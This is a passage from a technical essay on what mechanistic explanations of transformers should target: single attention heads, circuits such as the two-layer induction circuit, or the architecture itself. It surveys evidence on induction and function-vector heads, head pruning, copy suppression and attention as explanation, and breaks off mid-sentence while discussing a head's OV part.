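# What Mechanistic Explanations of Transformers Should Target: Components, Circuits or the Architecture

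## What is a transformer, and what would a mechanistic explanation of one say?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly passing information between positions in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and GPT-3 and most large language models since then use some version of it. Engineers design the network, but they don't write the procedures it learns to use. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and nobody knows beforehand what procedures will result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

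Researchers disagree about whether such a recovered description should cover a single part of the network, a group of connected parts that carries out one task, or the general design that all transformers share.

### From text to prediction

The original 2017 transformer had two halves, one to read a sentence and one to write its translation. Most modern language models keep only the writing half, the decoder, which predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-3). An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector (12,288 numbers in GPT-3), and the model adds information about the token's position.

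This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model then applies a series of blocks, 96 in GPT-3. Each block holds an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). If we leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, a block performs two additions at each position $t$:

$$r'_t = r_t + \mathrm{Attn}(r_1,\dots,r_t), \qquad r^{\text{next}}_t = r'_t + \mathrm{MLP}(r'_t)$$

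Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information but that does no processing itself. They also point out that its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it accordingly would leave the outputs unchanged. Anyone looking for meaningful parts of the stream therefore has to look for directions, and nothing in the architecture indicates which directions are meaningful.

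Only the attention layer moves information between positions. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the "neurons", 49,152 per layer in GPT-3), and projects the result back into the stream. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

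A transformer with no blocks embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer needs attention heads to use any words before the current one.

### What one attention head computes

An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions, and each attention layer contains several that run in parallel (96 per layer in GPT-3). Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors of the tokens so far. The head has four learned matrices. It uses three of them to compute queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then computes

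$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(X) = A\,V\,W_O$$

Each entry of $QK^T$ is the dot product of one position's query with another position's key, and scores how strongly the first position should attend to the second. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length. A mask removes the scores for later positions, so that no position receives information from those after it. Softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to one, giving the attention pattern $A$.

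Substituting the definitions gives a more revealing form:

$$QK^{T} = X\,(W_Q W_K^{T})\,X^{T}, \qquad A\,V\,W_O = A\,X\,(W_V W_O)$$

The four matrices matter only through two products. The QK part, $W_QW_K^T$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV part, $W_VW_O$, determines what information the head moves from those positions and how it writes this into the stream. Elhage and colleagues, who omit the scaling factor from the formula, show that the two parts can be studied separately. If we record the attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the logits of a model without MLP layers become a linear function of the tokens.

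The split has observable consequences. In small one-layer models without MLPs, the same team found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". These heads also raise the probability of the wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK part depends on the earlier word and the current word, and the OV part depends on the earlier word and the next one, so no single head can treat the three words as a unit. The form of a head makes these errors possible, and training determines which phrases they affect.

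Heads in the same layer also do not interact. The usual presentation joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and adding the products, so each head makes a separate contribution to the layer's output.

### What the architecture fixes and what training fixes

The word "transformer" can refer to a general plan, one specified network, or a network with its learned weights. An explanation that is true of one may not be true of the others.

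| Object | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family: all models built on the same general plan | The additive residual stream, the alternation of attention and MLP layers, the form of a head | Size, details such as normalisation, training data, weights |
| Architecture: the plan of operations and connections for one network, before training | Number of layers and heads, vector lengths, vocabulary, longest possible input | Every learned weight |
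| Trained model: one architecture with one set of learned weights | The complete function from input to output probabilities | The internal values that arise on a particular prompt |

In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) count the learned and prompt-dependent numbers in GPT-3. Training fixes about 174.6 billion parameters, which stay the same whatever the user types. For each token of a prompt, the model then computes a further 4,718,592 numbers, among them the token's keys and values, which transform other vectors much as weights do. A 200-token prompt produces about 944 million of these numbers, equal to 0.54 per cent of the learned total. This percentage does not measure how much the prompt-dependent values matter.

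GPT-3's architecture specifies 9,216 attention heads, each with a QK part and an OV part, but not what any head does. With random weights, the network would have the same heads but no skill. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were largely devoted to copying earlier tokens, a division of labour that the architecture does not require.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

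Philosophers of science have worked out what it means to explain something by its mechanism, mostly with biology in mind. Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept, which requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Under this definition, a mechanism need not work regularly or perform a function.

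A mechanistic explanation therefore has to supply a phenomenon, parts, activities and an organisation. In the greenhouse effect, the phenomenon is that the Earth retains some of the sun's heat. The parts include the sun, the Earth's surface and certain gases. The sun radiates visible and ultraviolet light, the surface radiates infrared, and the gases absorb infrared. The organisation is that the gases surround the Earth, so the outgoing radiation has to pass through them.

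A mechanistic explanation starts with the phenomenon to be explained, because the phenomenon sets the mechanism's boundaries. A part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon, and philosophers have proposed tests of this "constitutive relevance". By the same standard, an object that does nothing is not a mechanism, and neither is a correlation. A list of a model's attention heads therefore explains nothing by itself. Finding a neuron that is active whenever the text is about cities is not an explanation either, because the rest of the model may not use that neuron.

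Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that interpretability researchers should seek explanations of this kind. They think sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, assigning these to parts, and checking the assignment by experiment. Their main example is an image classifier, InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced a curve detector of about 50,000 parameters across five layers. The team then set the weights of a replica by hand, following their account of the detector, and the replica responded to images much as the original did. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, interpret the field's aim in the same way, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) starts from Bechtel and Abrahamsen's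 definition.

In practice, researchers use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings in interpretability research. The narrow technical meaning requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and the broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier. Some researchers have since required a complete causal path from input to output, a stricter standard than the narrow technical meaning and one that most early work in the field would not meet.

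Only the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" comes close to the philosophers' definition. It is also the meaning that matters for choosing a target, because there would be little to disagree about if any inspection of a model's internals counted as mechanistic.

### Ablation and activation patching

Causal claims need interventions, and two are standard. In ablation, the researcher removes a part's contribution, for example by replacing one head's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and measures what changes. If the behaviour collapses, the model was relying on that head, or at least could not produce the behaviour without it under those conditions.

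Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists what the experiment needs: a clean input that produces the behaviour, a corrupted input that does not, a site to patch, and a metric $m$. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input, inserts the value that the site had in the clean run, and calculates how much of the behaviour returns:

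$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France, the corrupted prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and the metric is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The metric is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises the corrupted run's metric to 2.6, then $\rho$ is 0.8, which means the head's output carried most of the information that distinguished the two prompts.

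Neither method is conclusive by itself. Ablating a part may have little effect because another part does the same job. A patched value may be inconsistent with the model's other activations and push the model into a state that no real input would produce. Zhao therefore treats a successful patch as evidence that a site is relevant on the prompts tested, not as proof that it is the only cause.

Both methods also require the researcher to choose a part first. They are harder to apply to the architecture because removing a design feature from a trained model disrupts the weights that training fitted around it. A fair test therefore usually requires training another model without the feature.

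### Three candidate targets

The most obvious target is a component, a single part of the model. Attention heads and neurons are components built into the architecture, with clear boundaries, and they are easy to ablate. But they may be the wrong units. Williams and colleagues note that they often don't match any meaningful function. Zhao distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, the variables the model computes with. A feature can be spread over many neurons, each of which may also take part in other features. Some researchers therefore prefer learned components, which they find by analysing the model's activity.

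A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular task. It comes closer to the philosophers' idea of a mechanism because it includes the organisation of the parts as well as the parts themselves, and only those relevant to the task. The architecture does not specify circuits, so researchers have to find them, and each result holds for one behaviour on one range of prompts. Zhao observes that an explanation of how a model copies a name does not automatically extend to how it answers factual questions.

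The third candidate is the architecture family. Giunti and Garavaglia redescribe the standard transformer as groups of simple networks in which the outputs of some become the weights of others. Inside a head, for example, the keys computed from the prompt form the matrix that multiplies the queries. This is true of every model with such heads, however it was trained. In a companion paper, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), they use this dependence to explain why a small change of prompt can sharply alter a model's behaviour, though they concede that it does not give a complete causal explanation of individual outputs. The dependence also exists in a network with random weights, so it cannot by itself explain a skill that appears only after training.

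Kästner and Crook exclude this third target, the architecture, saying that they are interested in the structure that emerges through training and not in what programmers specify beforehand. Yet both pairs of authors appeal to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, which cannot settle their disagreement because it leaves open which phenomenon needs explaining. An explanation of why one model gives a certain answer has to mention parts that training shaped, but an explanation of why the processing in any transformer depends on the prompt need not mention particular weights. The difficult cases are capacities that many trained transformers share and no untrained one has, since a head, a circuit and the architecture may all belong in the explanation.

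## How does one behaviour look when explained by a head, a circuit and the architecture?

Induction means completing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B". Researchers have explained this behaviour by a head, by a circuit and by the architecture, so it is useful for comparing the three. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as finding, at each position, the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputting the token that followed it, or a blank symbol if there was no earlier occurrence.

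If each word in the text "Mrs Potter phoned Mrs" is one token, the correct output at the fourth position is "Potter". General knowledge of English is little help here, since thousands of surnames can follow "Mrs".

### What the head does

The component account describes one attention head. At the second "Mrs", the head attends to "Potter", the token after the first "Mrs", and raises the logit of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues named such heads induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined an induction head as one that attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

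The standard test uses a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, nothing the model has learned about which words go together can help it. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head pays to the right place:

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the second copy of token $i$ to the token that followed its first copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

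The account also predicts a particular error. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting this "Potter" as induction heads formed during training, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

The definition covers only what the head attends to and what it outputs, not how it can find "Potter", a token that looks nothing like "Mrs".

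### How two heads complete the pattern

The circuit account adds a second head in an earlier layer. This previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. In the example, the computation runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to the residual stream at each position. Position 2 now holds "Potter" together with a record of "Mrs", position 3 holds "phoned" with a record of "Potter", and position 4 holds "Mrs" with a record of "phoned".
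2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "Mrs".
3. It computes its keys from the records of preceding tokens. Only position 2 has a record of "Mrs", so only its key matches the query, and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV part copies "Potter" from position 2 to position 4, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "Potter".

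The third step is the important one, and Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's key. Let $e$ stand for a token's embedding and $M$ for the previous-token head's OV product. The attention score from position 4 to position 2 then includes the term

$$e_{\text{Mrs}}\,\left(W_QW_K^{T}\right)\,\left(e_{\text{Mrs}}M\right)^{T}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head. Training has to shape these matrices so that the term is large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise.

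Elhage and colleagues checked this in the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. They calculated one matrix that compares the current token with each record and one that maps the attended token to the logits. For every induction head, both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that a token matches itself and raises its own logit. They later corrected a software error in their measurements of composition. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal version, and even this small model had a more complicated one.

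*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer model on a synthetic task until it reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. It then removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at what they had been in a normal run. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points. The first-layer heads matter because of what they supply to the second layer, so a component account based only on their direct effect on the prediction would imply that they were useless.

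The same kind of circuit exists in ordinary language models. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a pair of heads in GPT-2 in which head 11 of layer 4 attends to the previous token and feeds the key of head 5 in layer 5. But a full account is hard to reach even in small models. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests hypotheses about a two-layer model without MLPs by replacing whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour survives. The test confirmed which components and computations were important, but the researchers did not find a hypothesis that was fully specific or fully understandable to a human.

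### Why the standard architecture needs a second layer

Heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output. In the first layer, the key at "Potter" depends only on the word "Potter" and its position, so it contains no information about "Mrs" and a query for "Mrs" cannot match it. Two heads can therefore compose only if one is in a later layer than the other.

This argument rules out the two-head circuit in a single layer, but a one-layer model might solve the task in some other way. Sanford and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible method. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task on all inputs of length $n$, then

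$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length. The result holds even for an alphabet of three symbols.

It places few limits on the transformer. Queries, keys and values may be any functions of a token and its position, and any function may convert the attention layer's result into an output, so adding an MLP after that layer would not help. It does assume that each key and value depends on only one position, and that the model must be right on every input.

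The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number $i$. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must work out her $i$-th bit. Since she does not know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can do induction. Alice and Bob build a sequence of length $n = 2k+1$ in which Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts "?" just before the bit he wants, 0 before each of the others, and another "?" at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

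$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The correct induction output at the final "?" is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

At that last position, each head computes a weighted average over the whole sequence, $(A+B)/(Z_A+Z_B)$. Here $A$ and $Z_A$ are the weighted sum of values and the total weight from Alice's positions, and $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same quantities for the rest. Alice can compute her share alone, because each term depends on a single token and its position. She sends Bob $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$ for every head, which takes at most $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Bob adds his share and computes the answer. Her message must contain at least $k$ bits, so $Chmp \geq k = (n-1)/2$.

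With two layers, the argument fails when Alice computes her share, because the second-layer keys at her positions may depend on Bob's tokens, which a previous-token head may have copied there. Two layers are also enough for the task. Sanford and colleagues cite constructions with a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and a precision that grows only with $\log n$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer suffices, without MLPs.

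The bound describes how the required size of a one-layer model grows with context length, and it excludes very little at realistic sizes. For one layer of GPT-3 at 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 19 million, while the model accepts only 2,048 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out induction in a single layer of that width. Whether a model learns induction in practice also depends on training. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models were not. Even two-layer models take time to form the circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in a simplified setting that this training time grows with the square of the context length.

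The need for a second layer also belongs to standard attention and not to transformers of every design. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key at position $j-1$, in proportions set by training:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

This "smeared key" performs the previous-token head's function within a single layer, and it violates the assumption that a key depends on only one position. One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the ability that ordinary one-layer models lacked. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) applies a similar shift to both keys and values, and proves that one layer with one head can then represent induction.

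### Three questions about one behaviour

These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The component account describes what one head contributes, the circuit account explains how the model completes the pattern, and the architecture account explains why a standard transformer needs either a second layer or a first layer that widens with the input.

None of the three explanations can be derived from the others. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second induction circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to find the next token. An explanation of the induction head alone would be the same for both circuits. A two-layer network with random weights meets the architectural requirement but cannot complete any pattern.

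These differences are easy to miss because papers use the term "induction head" for different things. Elhage and colleagues use it for the second of the two heads, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses it for a circuit, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses it for a function from sequences to sequences that a whole transformer computes. The claim "induction heads need two layers" is therefore true of the standard circuit but false of a single head, which occupies one layer.

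### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in models of any size. If so, the component account would extend from one narrow behaviour to one of the most important abilities of language models.

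Olsson et al. measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed during the same period. When the architecture was changed to mix each token's key with the previous token's key ("smeared keys"), the jump came earlier and also occurred in one-layer models. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning.

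They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition on random tokens and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another matched lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on correct positions. This suggested that a head could copy from places with similar meanings as well as from exact matches.

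"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, where it has no ablations. It also offers a rival explanation, that the jump in in-context learning might mark the point at which a model learns to compose heads at all, with induction heads as one result among several.

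*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the claim against a rival component, the function-vector head, which carries a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

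Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two sets did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An ordinary ablation of induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads of each type while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other type, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

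In models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either type had similar effects. For the token-loss difference, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap between the two types shrank as models grew.

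The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Olsson and colleagues made their claim about the token-loss difference, on which induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt undermine the inference from that claim to learning a task from examples. However, they selected function-vector heads by their causal effect on prompts with examples, and induction heads by where they attend in random text, so the selection of function-vector heads was closer to the outcome they measured. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

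Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They conjectured that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

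*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea by training two one-billion-parameter models from scratch, one normally and one with a loss that ignored every token induction could have predicted, 31.7 per cent of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the first's, and one head scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random kept its ability to copy over the first 5,000 steps, so the drop in copying was due to which tokens were ignored.

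The modified model could still learn tasks whose answers it had to generate, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Its accuracy averaged 19.5 per cent over 34 such tasks, against 20.6 for the normal model. Some of the normal model's successes came from repeating answers that appeared among the examples. With such cases excluded, the modified model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1. The modified model did much worse when the answer was in the prompt. It picked the first of five listed items correctly 17.1 per cent of the time, against 95.6 for the normal model. Its token-loss difference also worsened during training, which suggests that this measure mostly tracks copying.

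This experiment is the best evidence so far against a strong stepping-stone account, because it changed how induction heads develop rather than only removing them afterwards, and function-vector heads still formed. But some prefix matching survived, so the experiment cannot show that induction is unnecessary. The main comparison used one training run per condition, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

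Other ablations support a role for induction heads but don't establish how large it is. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the top induction head from small models hurt performance on a synthetic copying task, but removing the MLP in the same layer hurt it as much or more. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance after ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text. Heads chosen by that score alone may include function-vector heads, the confound Yin and Steinhardt identified. Induction heads also differ from one another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy single tokens from heads that carry the representation of a whole word, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes heads that match long prefixes from those that match short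 ones.

The balance between the two types of head also depends on how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard 36-layer model with three billion parameters. The second grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples and induction heads more for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But ablating larger fractions of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network.

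## Are attention heads working parts of the model?

Induction heads are easy to treat as parts of the model because a simple test on repeated tokens identifies them. Most heads have no such test. Anyone who explains a model in terms of heads has to show that a head is a real unit of the model's computation and not just a convenient way to divide the network.

### Separate terms that researchers can switch off

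The architecture gives a good reason to start with heads, since each one adds its own term to the residual stream. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch in front of every term:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{h}\xi_h\,\mathrm{head}_h(X),\qquad \xi_h\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting $\xi_h$ to 0 removes head $h$ without changing the other heads in that layer. But it changes the input to later layers, which may change their outputs.

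This additive form guarantees that researchers can remove a head, but not that the head has a function.

### Specialised heads and removable heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, looked for functions in the encoder of translation models, which is the half that reads the source sentence. Their encoder had 48 heads in six layers. They estimated how much each head contributed to the model's top prediction, using a method that passes credit backwards from the output. In each layer, a few heads received far more credit than the others, and these heads often fell into one of the following types:

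- Positional heads gave their largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time.
- Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. The best head found the object in 78 per cent of cases, while a rule that always picked the most common distance found it in 41 per cent.
- One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

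The team then gave each head a gate, added a penalty for every gate that stayed open, and continued training. On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads this way lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points from about 30. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed, which suggests that their functions mattered for translation.

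The other 38 heads were not necessarily useless. Training continued during the pruning, so the surviving heads could adapt. Models that started with the reduced number of heads also did worse than models pruned down to it. In the smallest configuration, which also had few heads in the decoder, the model that started small scored 28.41 and the pruned model scored 28.90. Some heads may therefore help a model to learn even if the finished model can work without them.

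Michel and colleagues removed heads without any retraining. When they switched off the 96 encoder heads of a larger translation model one at a time, only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. Although most heads could be removed individually with little effect, the model could not lose most of them at once. Its performance fell sharply when it lost more than about 20 per cent of all its heads. For BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, the limit was about 40 per cent.

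The effect of removing heads also depended on where they were. Many layers worked about as well with their single best head as with all 16. In the last layer that connects the decoder to the source sentence, the same reduction lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this unevenness to decide which heads should keep full attention. It measured how much each head of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, contributed to finding a fact in a long text. A few heads in a layer contributed substantially, while many of their neighbours contributed almost nothing. The important heads kept full attention, and the rest were given linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model matched the long-context performance of a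 design that chose between the two forms layer by layer, with three linear layers for every full one. This is good evidence that heads are a useful level at which to modify a model, but weaker evidence about what the original heads did, since the conversion involved further training.

Theoretical work suggests why a model might have both specialised and removable heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified task with a known number of hidden features. If the model has $H$ heads and the task has $F$ features, pruning can remove about $H-F$ heads without much loss, which leaves roughly one head per feature. Under ordinary softmax, the surplus heads add noise because each head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still attends to irrelevant tokens. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) explains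 specialisation as a way to keep different relations from interfering with one another. Dividing the available key dimensions among several heads prevents this interference, but a head with too few dimensions cannot represent a relation properly.

### Copy suppression: an almost complete account of one head

A label such as "syntactic head" describes one thing a head does, but the head may also do other things. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tries to account for everything one head does on ordinary text. The head is number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, written 10.7, with layers and heads counted from zero.

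The main example is the text "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The head suppresses a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text.

The weights support both halves of this account. In the QK part, which determines where the head attends, a query built from a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other key for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. For the OV part, which determines what the head writes, the team calculated the effect of attending to a given token. In 84.70 per cent of cases, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

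To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers deleted everything except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these outputs they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that of removing the head's whole direct effect on the output:

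$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}=0.769$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their original values. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on a large sample of web text. In the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, the share was 88.1 per cent.

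This is one of the best results for the component account, because it covers a broad range of text and states how much it leaves unexplained. But McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly and when weakly. Their analysis of the QK part also uses idealised inputs that do not fully match what the head receives. They found signs of copy suppression in larger models, but give no comparable account of how it works there.

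### What an attention pattern leaves out

Researchers often begin with a head's attention pattern because it is easy to display and read. In 2019, researchers disputed whether such a pattern explains an output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then use one attention layer to weight its words. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

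Neither condition held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, shifting the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the network's output at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a trained model that would produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found them by shuffling the original weights or running an automated search, separately for each text, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The parameters that produce attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so the weights are not independent parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation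 need not be the only possible one.

They therefore trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that the weights could not change as much. They also gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. In identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), so the original weights clearly carried information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the original ones.

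Neither paper tested transformer heads, but one of Jain and Wallace's results is relevant to them. The correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 in a network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" already contains information about the surrounding words, so weight on that position is partly weight on those words too. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer, because earlier heads have moved information between positions.

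A transformer head also has an OV part. What it moves from position $j$ to position $t$ is

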